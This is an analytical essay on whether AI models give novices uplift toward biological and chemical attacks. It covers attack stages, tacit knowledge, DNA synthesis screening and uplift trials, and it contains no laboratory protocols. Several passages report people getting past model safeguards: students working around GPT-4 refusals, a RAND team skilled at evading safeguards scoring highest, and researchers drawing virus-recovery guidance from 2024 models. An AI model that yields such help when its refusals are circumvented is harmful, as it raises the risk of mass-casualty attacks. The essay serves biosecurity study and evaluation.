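Attacks are rare even among people who already have relevant skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Far more people have advanced training than did 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and that most people don't want to commit it.

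This supports the first step of the argument but weakens the last one. A model that supplies the skill to carry out a biological attack raises the risk much more if attacks are rare because hardly anyone has that skill than if they are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. The record of trained biologists suggests that few of them want to. But if training filters out violent people, that record is weak evidence about everyone else. Novices haven't tried, but that isn't useful evidence of what they want, because until now they would have had almost no chance of succeeding.

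Crimes that need little skill are a better guide to what untrained people want. Amodei predicts that if the limits on ability disappeared, a substantial number of people with the motive but less ability would begin to attack, as they already do in school shootings. Shootings show that some people want to kill many strangers, but not that the same people would choose a slow and technical method when a fast one is available.

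The number of attempts also depends on how hard the task looks. Righetti notes that people usually explain the absence of epidemic terrorism by its technical difficulty, which is partly why so few have tried. Sandbrink adds that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, which alone raises the risk that someone succeeds. A model could therefore increase $N$ as well as $p$, and could increase $N$ even if its help were poor. Righetti allows for this by assuming that the rate of attempts by non-experts doubles once the AI system exists.

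The rate of attempts is also not stable over time. Amodei observes that styles of mass murder spread almost like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the two decades after that. He knows of no technological change that caused the shift, and thinks that murderers were copying one another. The number of biological attacks could stay near zero for decades after they became feasible, or rise after a single notorious case.

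A small number of attempts can still matter if the harm per success is large enough. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have so far been rare and have caused few casualties, but that a pandemic would be so destructive that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an attack sets off an epidemic. With a number that large, a small error in either of the other two terms changes expected deaths by thousands a year.

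### Are skilled people less likely to want to attack?

The invented example assumes that one person in a million turns violent in both groups. Amodei thinks experts are less violent than average, which would make novices more important than in the example. Two pieces of evidence suggest otherwise.

One objection to the argument is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei raises this himself and attributes it to a selection effect. If an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if skilled people are less inclined to violence. This is a good answer for attacks that need skill, but a weaker one if educated people are also over-represented among terrorists whose attacks need hardly any.

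The other is the set of rates in Righetti's model. He assumes that a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely as a science graduate to try to make a virus in a given year, and thirty times as likely as someone with neither qualification. But these are rates of choosing a particular method. A virologist who wants to kill people is more likely than other murderers to think of using a virus, so Righetti could be right about what violent experts would do even if Amodei is right that experts are less violent.

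The novice argument still holds at Righetti's rates because novices far outnumber experts. His model has about 133 science graduates for each biologist with a doctorate, so even if the biologists are ten times as likely to try, would-be attackers among the graduates outnumber those among the biologists by about 13 to 1. In the invented example, making experts ten times as likely to attack raises their expected successes from 0.003 to 0.03 a year, still a tenth of the 0.3 a year that novices reach with a 1% chance of success. But the order reverses at smaller uplifts, and doubling the experts' chance of success would then add ten times as many expected successes as doubling the novices'.

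### Would a novice persist?

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, one he has rarely heard, is that people may never actually use a model for a biological attack even if it would be useful to them in principle. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months even with a model's instructions, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

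Other parts of the frameworks' reasoning strengthen the objection. Under its earlier CBRN-3 threshold, Anthropic assumed that a novice would spend up to a year on the project. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months, though it says it can't confidently rule out that a single long session would be enough. A model may remove the need for a doctorate, but a novice would still have to do careful work for months without drawing attention. Someone without the discipline to get through the training may also lack the discipline for this, so part of the old filter may remain.

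Amodei replies that this is weak protection. Ideological terrorists do invest time, as the 9/11 hijackers did, and he expects that sooner or later someone's main goal will be to kill as many people as possible. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a violent extremist can have the persistence for difficult technical work. It doesn't show how common such people are, and his work was in chemistry, not biology.

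In the formula, lack of persistence reduces $N$. Suppose only 3 of the 30 novice attackers in the example keep going long enough to matter. With a 1% chance each, they succeed on average 0.03 times a year instead of 0.3. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five years falls from about 78% to about 14%. Someone who thinks persistence is rare should therefore be much less worried, although 0.03 successes a year is still ten times the novices' original 0.003.

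Amodei also says that such a motive only has to arise once. One attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Overall, he would bet against an immediate attack once attacks become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one over several years and across millions of people.

### The case for putting experts first

Some critics accept all of this but still think a novice trigger is in the wrong place. They argue that help to experts matters more and arrives earlier.

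Uplift to trained people may arrive before uplift to novices, because getting useful help from a model takes some expertise. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a paradox in which people who need a model's help won't know when it is giving them bad advice. Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, says in the same article that people with an advanced degree in biology may have a better chance of benefiting than those with no scientific background. If she is right, by the time a model can take a novice through a long project, similar models will have been helping trained people for a while, and a developer that waits for uplift to novices will act too late.

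Some of the evidence fits this argument. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found its models helped experts with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. But every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment, so this early help covered only part of the work.

Help to experts may matter more because an expert may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, while a novice lacks nearly all of them. Most of the people who have come closest to success in the past were trained. Amodei cites Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Sandbrink notes that al-Qaeda's lead scientist on biological weapons was a microbiologist. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological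 weapons* reports that the cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientific researchers. Experts might also do more harm per success, because they, unlike novices, could use design tools to make something worse than the known agents covered by the novice tier.

Defenders of the novice trigger can reply that a first trigger has to mark the point at which opening a model to everyone creates a risk of its own, even if that risk is not the largest. This fits OpenAI's "net new" criterion, since novices who become capable are a new kind of attacker, and wider access creates more of them. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model open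 to the public, lower for vetted access, and potentially higher for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The reply explains why a developer would tie its safeguards for general release to novices, but it doesn't deal with the problem of timing. Suppose a model doubles experts' chance of success and does nothing for novices, so that no trigger fires. In the invented example, this adds 0.003 successes a year. A model that raises novices' chance of success to 1% adds about 0.3 a year, a hundred times as much. On those numbers, several years of unguarded help to experts would add fewer successes than one month of unguarded help to novices.

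But the comparison assumes that experts are no more inclined to attack than novices and do no more damage. If experts were ten times as likely to try, as Righetti assumes in comparing them with science graduates, and did ten times the harm, a year of doubled help to experts would be as bad as a year of novices succeeding 1% of the time. The effect is less extreme on his own figures. If a model doubled the biologists' ability and helped nobody else, attempts by capable people would rise by about half, from 17 to 26 per thousand years. That is well short of the rise to 190 in his full scenario, but hard to dismiss.

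A developer could respond without moving the trigger by measuring help to experts first and treating a rise as a warning that help to novices may follow, much as Microsoft's Medium level would allow. It is unclear how much warning this would give, because experts may not benefit first. Joe Torres, who worked on a laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI makes the most difference to experts with laboratory experience or to "AI power users" who are skilled at using a model.

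## What still stops a novice: materials, laboratory skill and tacit knowledge

The argument from numbers relied on a hypothetical case in which a model raised novices' chance of success from 0.01% to 1%. Critics of the novice trigger doubt that advice can help that much. Novices also lack materials, equipment, hands-on skill and a way to deliver the weapon, and even a model that explains everything perfectly supplies none of these. If those gaps are what stop novices, a trigger based on a model's knowledge will be met long before the model can help anyone kill thousands.

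*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes an early version of this objection. It reviewed the evidence and found that the public language models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. That finding is out of date because models have improved a great deal since. The paper's structural point is less dated. Someone must physically make and release a biological agent before anyone is harmed, and researchers had no detailed account of how better information at the start of a project changes the chance of finishing it.

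### The stages of a weapons project

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages, adapted from OpenAI's breakdown and two earlier analyses, and name the main barrier at each stage.

| Stage | The task in general terms | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an approach and gathering what others have written | Information |
| Acquiring | Getting the starting materials | Physical access, and screening by suppliers |
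| Making | Doing the laboratory work | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulating | Turning the product into a stable, usable form | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivering | Getting it to the intended victims | Physical and operational |

Their third stage is modifying an agent. Novice tiers cover existing weapons, so the equivalent stage for a novice is making a known agent, which also depends on hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues add a sixth stage, avoiding detection, where the barrier is the institutions that watch for attacks.

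Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing or by watching others, and that written instructions convey poorly. It is the main barrier at two of the five stages in the table, and physical obstacles are the main barrier at another two. Only planning depends mainly on information, although information also helps with some of the laboratory work. Most published tests of AI models measure planning and laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues find no agreed way to test how much a model helps with formulation and delivery. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, likewise told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood. Developers therefore know most about planning, which was probably the smallest obstacle for novices even without AI.

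### Why the stages multiply

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of completing the project is a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k,$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of getting through the first stage and each later $p_i$ is the chance of getting through stage $i$ for someone who has already got through all the earlier ones.

Take some invented numbers, with formulating and delivering merged into one stage. A novice who has only the internet has a 0.2 chance of producing a sound plan, then a 0.1 chance of acquiring the materials, a 0.05 chance of making the agent, and a 0.1 chance of formulating and delivering it. The product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Now add a model:

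- If it raises the planning stage to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the chance of completing the project becomes 0.00045. This is 4.5 times higher and still only about 1 in 2,200.
- If it also raises the making stage from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance becomes 0.0045, or about 1 in 220.

In the first case, the ratio makes the model look dangerous, while the gain is 0.035 percentage points.

Because no probability can rise above 1, help at a stage that starts at $p$ can multiply the total by at most $1/p$. Here, flawless planning advice could multiply it by at most 5, and flawless help with the making stage by at most 20. To get the hundredfold increase that the argument from numbers relied on, the model would have to make both stages certain. These limits depend on the starting numbers. If planning were the stage at which nearly every novice fails, good advice alone could raise the total enormously,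 and the objection would fail.

Raising the probability of success at planning to 0.9 may not even give the full factor of 4.5. Someone who can work out a sound plan unaided is probably abler than average, and will do better at the bench too. If a model gets less able people through the planning stage, the later probabilities may fall. But good planning can also make the later stages easier. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced test questions on hazardous knowledge, responds to the claim that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck by arguing that some kinds of knowledge help people get past those obstacles. A model that steers a novice towards a simpler project would raise several of the probabilities.

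### More than one way through a stage

The product treats each stage as a single gate. Anterola and colleagues think this is wrong for acquiring and delivering, because an attacker who fails one way can try another. If a stage has several routes and route $r$ works with probability $p_r$, then the chance that at least one works is

$$p_{\text{stage}} = 1 - \prod_r (1 - p_r).$$

With three routes to the materials, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the probability of passing that stage is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 0.27. The chance of completing the whole project is then 2.7 times what the single-gate calculation gives, so counting only one route understates the risk. Anterola and colleagues treat making and formulating differently, keeping each as a single gate.

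The figure of 0.27 is right only if the routes fail independently and the novice has time to try them all. A novice who fails at one route for lack of money or skill will often fail at the others for the same reason, and each further attempt is another chance to get caught. If every route failed for the same reason, three would be no better than one. For a lone novice, the true figure probably lies between 0.1 and 0.27. Anterola and colleagues don't settle how many real alternatives exist, and suspect that the answer depends on the kind of attacker.

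Defences are also weaker when one route can replace another. Completely closing one of the three routes lowers the stage's probability from 0.27 to 0.19, a fall of about 30%.

### The evidence that hands-on skill matters

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge matters comes from the history of state weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and has rarely given governments the results they expected, however much they spent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds that intangible factors also held back smaller efforts, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes the problem worse because people who have to hide their work can't easily learn from others.

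By this account, a lone novice is in the worst position, with no colleagues to learn from and nobody safe to ask. A model could partly fill that gap without adding another person who might reveal the plan. Sandbrink points out that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, so tools that let a few people do the work of many would remove one of the obstacles those programmes faced. AI may therefore weaken some of the barriers that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley documents, even if others remain.

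Which ones it weakens depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. Sandbrink uses a classification with three kinds:

- Somatic knowledge is in the body, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette. He expects AI assistants to leave it largely untouched.
- Weak tacit knowledge could be put into words but usually isn't, such as the small adjustments that make a published method work. An assistant that gives tailored advice could supply much of it.
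- Communal knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields, and a model trained on all those fields could bring it together.

By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models could already provide some of the practical expertise that people usually get only in a laboratory, and could help with troubleshooting in real time over video and audio. As Hindustan Times points out, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one is an essential skill that no textbook alone can teach. A model with live video of the experiment can help with this more as a supervisor would, but only if it correctly identifies what went wrong.

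Even before language models, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* that advances in information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. They also called the concept slippery, because people define it differently and few understand it well. This explains some of the disagreement about how long the barrier will last. Someone who thinks mainly of manual skill will expect it to last, while someone who thinks of undocumented tricks will expect it to fall quickly.

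### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful single case because the cult had nearly everything that a novice lacks. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult about its weapons work, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that research. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production facilities. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Over several years the cult made serious attempts with two biological agents and, as far as anyone can tell, harmed nobody with them.

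Bleek calls the failure overdetermined. The cult probably never had a dangerous version of either agent. Even with one, it would probably have struggled to grow the agent. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude production and dispersal would have left few victims outside the cult. Several of the probabilities in the product formula were low, so fixing any one problem would have changed little.

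The case also shows how narrow laboratory skill can be. The programme's head had trained on viruses, and Bleek thinks he lacked the hands-on knowledge of bacteria that the project required. His doctorate in a neighbouring speciality did not make up for this, and someone with a first degree in engineering would have much less relevant training.

But Aum is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge stops novices than people often suggest. It most plausibly failed because it never obtained a dangerous agent, in which case poor technique was not what stopped it. No legitimate supplier had turned the cult down. It avoided them, presumably because it feared that the police could trace the material after an attack. Bleek also blames bungling and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum did at least keep trying after repeated failures.

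Others draw the opposite lesson from the cult. Sandbrink notes that its lead scientist failed at a key laboratory step although he had access to relevant protocols, and thinks he might have succeeded with an assistant that tailored the instructions and helped with troubleshooting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from Aum to warn that individuals could become able to do work that once needed specialists and money. Both are conjectures about what AI would have changed. If Bleek is right that each obstacle had others behind it, an assistant would have had to help with most of them.

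In 2008, an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). No mass-casualty biological attack followed. But if hardly anybody tried in those years, the failed forecast is little evidence of how hard such an attack is.

### The case that the skill barrier is overrated

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, argue that safety assessments give false reassurance because they rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They try to list what a person needs to complete a technical project, and find that language models can describe these "elements of success". They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself explosives chemistry, and past efforts by scientists to write down the steps for building viruses. They also discussed recovering a live virus from commercially ordered synthetic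 DNA with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their judgment, all three gave accurate guidance.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, text can teach a novice more than sceptics assume, and models two years old could already produce that text. But they tested only what the models wrote and had no novice follow it in a laboratory. Accurate instructions help only if the reader can carry them out and notice when something has gone wrong, which is what people usually mean by tacit knowledge. The explosives case doesn't settle the question either, since chemistry seems to depend less on this kind of skill than microbiology does.

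In a laboratory study, novices got no significant uplift from 2025 models. A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Brent and McKelvey's models, by contrast, seemed accurate to experts who already knew the subject. Newer models may give better advice, so the novices' failure is a poor guide to how they would do with good advice.

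It is still an open question how much a lack of laboratory skill stops a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but also cites an analysis that calls them overstated. It adds that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have laboratory skills and need only the information, so the skill barrier may matter much less for them.

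### Machines and services that do the work

A novice doesn't need somatic knowledge, the physical skill learned through practice, for laboratory steps that a machine performs. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and automated equipment runs the experiments. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says these laboratories are increasingly useful, partly because of general-purpose AI, and that partial automation may spread skills that used to be a barrier to weapons development. People are still needed to oversee the work and carry out the plans.

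Anterola and colleagues argue that the barriers at the later stages hold for now but are eroding, and they cite several recent systems as evidence. One automates the design of gene-editing experiments and is explicitly meant to help non-experts. Another, LabOS, connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work as it happens. Neither amounts to a weapons capability. Still, Anterola and colleagues treat the reassurance from these barriers as temporary and in need of monitoring, so they would make a shared threshold depend on uplift at the later stages.

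Novices who lack laboratory skill can also pay contract research firms to do part of the work. *The WMDP Benchmark* cites outsourcing, along with automation and community "biohacker" laboratories, as a reason to doubt that today's shortages of materials and equipment will last. But a novice who hires a company has to get the order past people who understand laboratory work, a risk that someone working alone avoids. How much outsourcing helps an attacker therefore depends on how carefully the companies check their orders.

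Nobody has a firm count of how many people the skill barrier now stops. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, that about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills in 2022 to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. Righetti's central figures imply that about 430,000 people, in a population of about 220 million, could make a virus in a laboratory without help from AI. That is about 14 times Esvelt's estimate, in a far smaller population. Part of the gap may arise because Righetti's figure includes people who could do it if they tried, as well as those who already know how. If Righetti's figure is nearer the truth, the skill barrier was already fairly low before AI, and attacks are rare more because of something else, such as lack of motive.

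### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can strengthen the barrier at the acquiring stage more easily than any other. A biological design is harmless until somebody turns it into a physical agent, which usually requires DNA from a company that makes it to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that, to screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fulfils, delays or rejects the order.

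For years, American companies screened orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a supplier whose own company screens, complains that screening costs money and delays orders, while a competitor who skips it may win the sale. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, one reason given in the letter was the real possibility that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. These companies apply novice triggers to their own models, and they were asking for a stronger physical barrier in case the knowledge barrier fails.

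NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

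A lone novice has no federal grant, so the policy does not bind the person a novice trigger is about. It could still affect that person indirectly, because a supplier that serves customers with and without federal grants may find it simpler to screen everyone. Suppliers are not required to do this, and NTI wants Congress to extend the rule to all of them. Bills are pending in both chambers.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that several American experts welcome the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply only in the United States and only to new machines, and that synthesis from scratch is not the only way to make a dangerous pathogen. Her last point is another example of the problem of substitutable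 routes, since even perfect screening would close one way of acquiring the materials and leave others open.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so how widely those standards spread depends heavily on whether Chinese companies adopt them too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers.

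Screening should work best against the novices these triggers cover. Gammack explains that comparing a sequence with databases works when the sequence resembles a known threat and becomes less reliable when AI redesigns the sequence. Novice tiers concern known threats, which the databases contain.

The danger from a given model therefore depends partly on rules unrelated to AI. If every supplier screened well, a model that taught novices all the theory would add less risk than the same model does now. A threshold such as OpenAI's High, which the company tests mainly by measuring a model's knowledge, would be reached at the same point regardless of screening. Google's threshold refers to additional expected harm, which leaves more room to account for better screening, although Google would have to estimate its effect.

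### How the barriers differ between weapons

Chemical weapons depend less on tacit knowledge than biological ones. The cult Aum failed with biological weapons, but it made a nerve agent and killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Presenting his team's findings, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A novice lacks that training, but if more of the work can be written down, a model that writes well should still help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones.

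Quantity and delivery are bigger obstacles for a chemical weapon than for an infectious one. An infectious agent can spread from person to person, but a chemical harms only the people it reaches, so killing thousands takes a large amount and an effective release. Transformer reports that the subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, and attributes the relatively low toll partly to the cult's failure to work out how to release the chemical. So a novice may be more likely to succeed with a chemical weapon than a biological one, but would probably do less harm. OpenAI uses biological tests as its indicator for both kinds, so it might not notice a model that was much better at helping with chemistry than with biology.

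A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the main barrier is acquiring the material rather than building the device. Governments license and guard the stronger radioactive sources, and advice from a model does little to change who can get them.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of AI governance with arms control, says they require billions of dollars, years of development, advanced technology, large enrichment facilities and materials that inspectors can detect. Aum also sought nuclear weapons and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, but it never came close to building one. If a novice has a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining the fissile material, the chance of completing the project can't be higher than that, even if a model makes every other stage certain.

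## What studies on paper and on computers find about novices

Most studies of whether novices could build a weapon test only written work, because researchers can't ask participants to build one. According to Hindustan Times, even making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention. Participants instead plan a project, draft laboratory instructions or answer difficult questions, and experts mark the results. These studies don't test manual skill or the ability to obtain materials and deliver a weapon.

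### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a set of tasks. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the attackers they are concerned about and randomly assign them to two groups. The baseline group usually has only the internet, and the other group also has the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. Both groups do the same tasks, and experts grade the answers blind, without knowing who had the model, so that their expectations about AI don't affect the marks.

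Two groups will differ a little by luck even if the model doesn't help. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would rarely produce one that large. They may also give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

Testing the model alone is much cheaper. A researcher gives it a fixed set of questions, known as a benchmark, and compares its score with human experts' scores. Developers can repeat the test for every release, but it measures how well the model answers questions, while uplift depends on how much help a novice manages to get from the model.

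### The first trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial of GPT-4 that included a baseline group. Of the 100 participants, half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The students roughly fit OpenAI's present definition of a novice, though they were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. Each participant spent up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. A specialist graded the answers blind on scales of 1 to 10.

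Access to GPT-4 raised the students' average accuracy by 0.25 points and the experts' by 0.88. Completeness rose by 0.41 points for students and 0.82 for experts. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is standard, because someone who tests dozens of differences will probably find one that looks significant by chance. But Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that the results would have been significant without it. OpenAI says the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only thing it tested.

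OpenAI's study was likely to detect only a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. If OpenAI corrected for every combination of its five measures, five tasks and two types of participant, the difference would have to exceed one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. At that size, the average person with the model would do better than about 85% of the people without it. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and argued that ordinary statistical methods guard against false positives, whereas missing a real danger may be much worse in a safety test.

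The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards, so the experts' larger gain may not mean that models help trained people first. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to work around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

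Participants without the model also did better than OpenAI had expected, because they easily found detailed instructions and troubleshooting tips online. A model adds less when the information is already readily available, and OpenAI concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck.

In a RAND trial reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model available in the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. A forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, quotes the main finding that plans written with and without a model were "statistically indistinguishable". No plan was viable, and the scores ranged from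 "untenable" to "problematic".

According to AI CERTs, the teams with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than the internet-only teams. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams using one of the two models scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 below. A team that specialised in getting round safeguards scored highest. One team's score is weak evidence, but it is consistent with refusals having held the others back. The trial had only 15 teams, with varied backgrounds, so it provides little evidence about novices in particular.

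### Anthropic's planning trials

In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic says the control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for the Claude 4 models had groups of 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two contracting firms. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

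In March 2025 Anthropic reported that novices with the model had done somewhat better than those without it, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later it launched Claude Opus 4. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons (Perrigo, *TIME*, 2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift in these trials notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

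With groups this small, one participant can change the result. In a group of eight, one person who scores 40 points above the rest raises the group's average by five points.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. In the same period, Amodei said that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some areas. If he had trials like these in mind, he was describing higher grades for written plans. A single fatal mistake makes a plan fail however good the rest of it is, so doubling the grade need not double the chance that the plan works.

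Counting critical errors avoids some of this problem. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial that measured both scores and critical errors. Average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Those with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Opus 4.6. The participants were biologists with doctorates, who should be better than novices at catching a model's mistakes.

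### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, wanted to avoid the small groups and the reliance on a single model that weakened Anthropic's trials. A real attacker could put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. The researchers let novices use various 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for up to 13 hours on the longest task. The control group could search the web but was not allowed to use AI summaries.

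The study tested 57 novices, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, on eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer computer-based tasks, each working either only with models or only without them.

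Novices with models gave correct answers about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one. Novices with models were correct about 3.4 times as often, a gain of 12 percentage points. The whole interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

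The models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, the control group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for that task. They suspect that this removed much of the model's advantage, because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If they are right, a good part of the uplift on the other sets came from help with finding information.

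### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of the eight sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built to measure practical laboratory judgment. In each of its 322 questions, the test-taker reads about a problem in an experiment and has to say what went wrong or what to do next. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts scored 22% on average on the portions of the test they answered.

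This low score partly reflects strict marking. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess has about a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. Novices without models scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing. Novices with models scored 27.7%, above the 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

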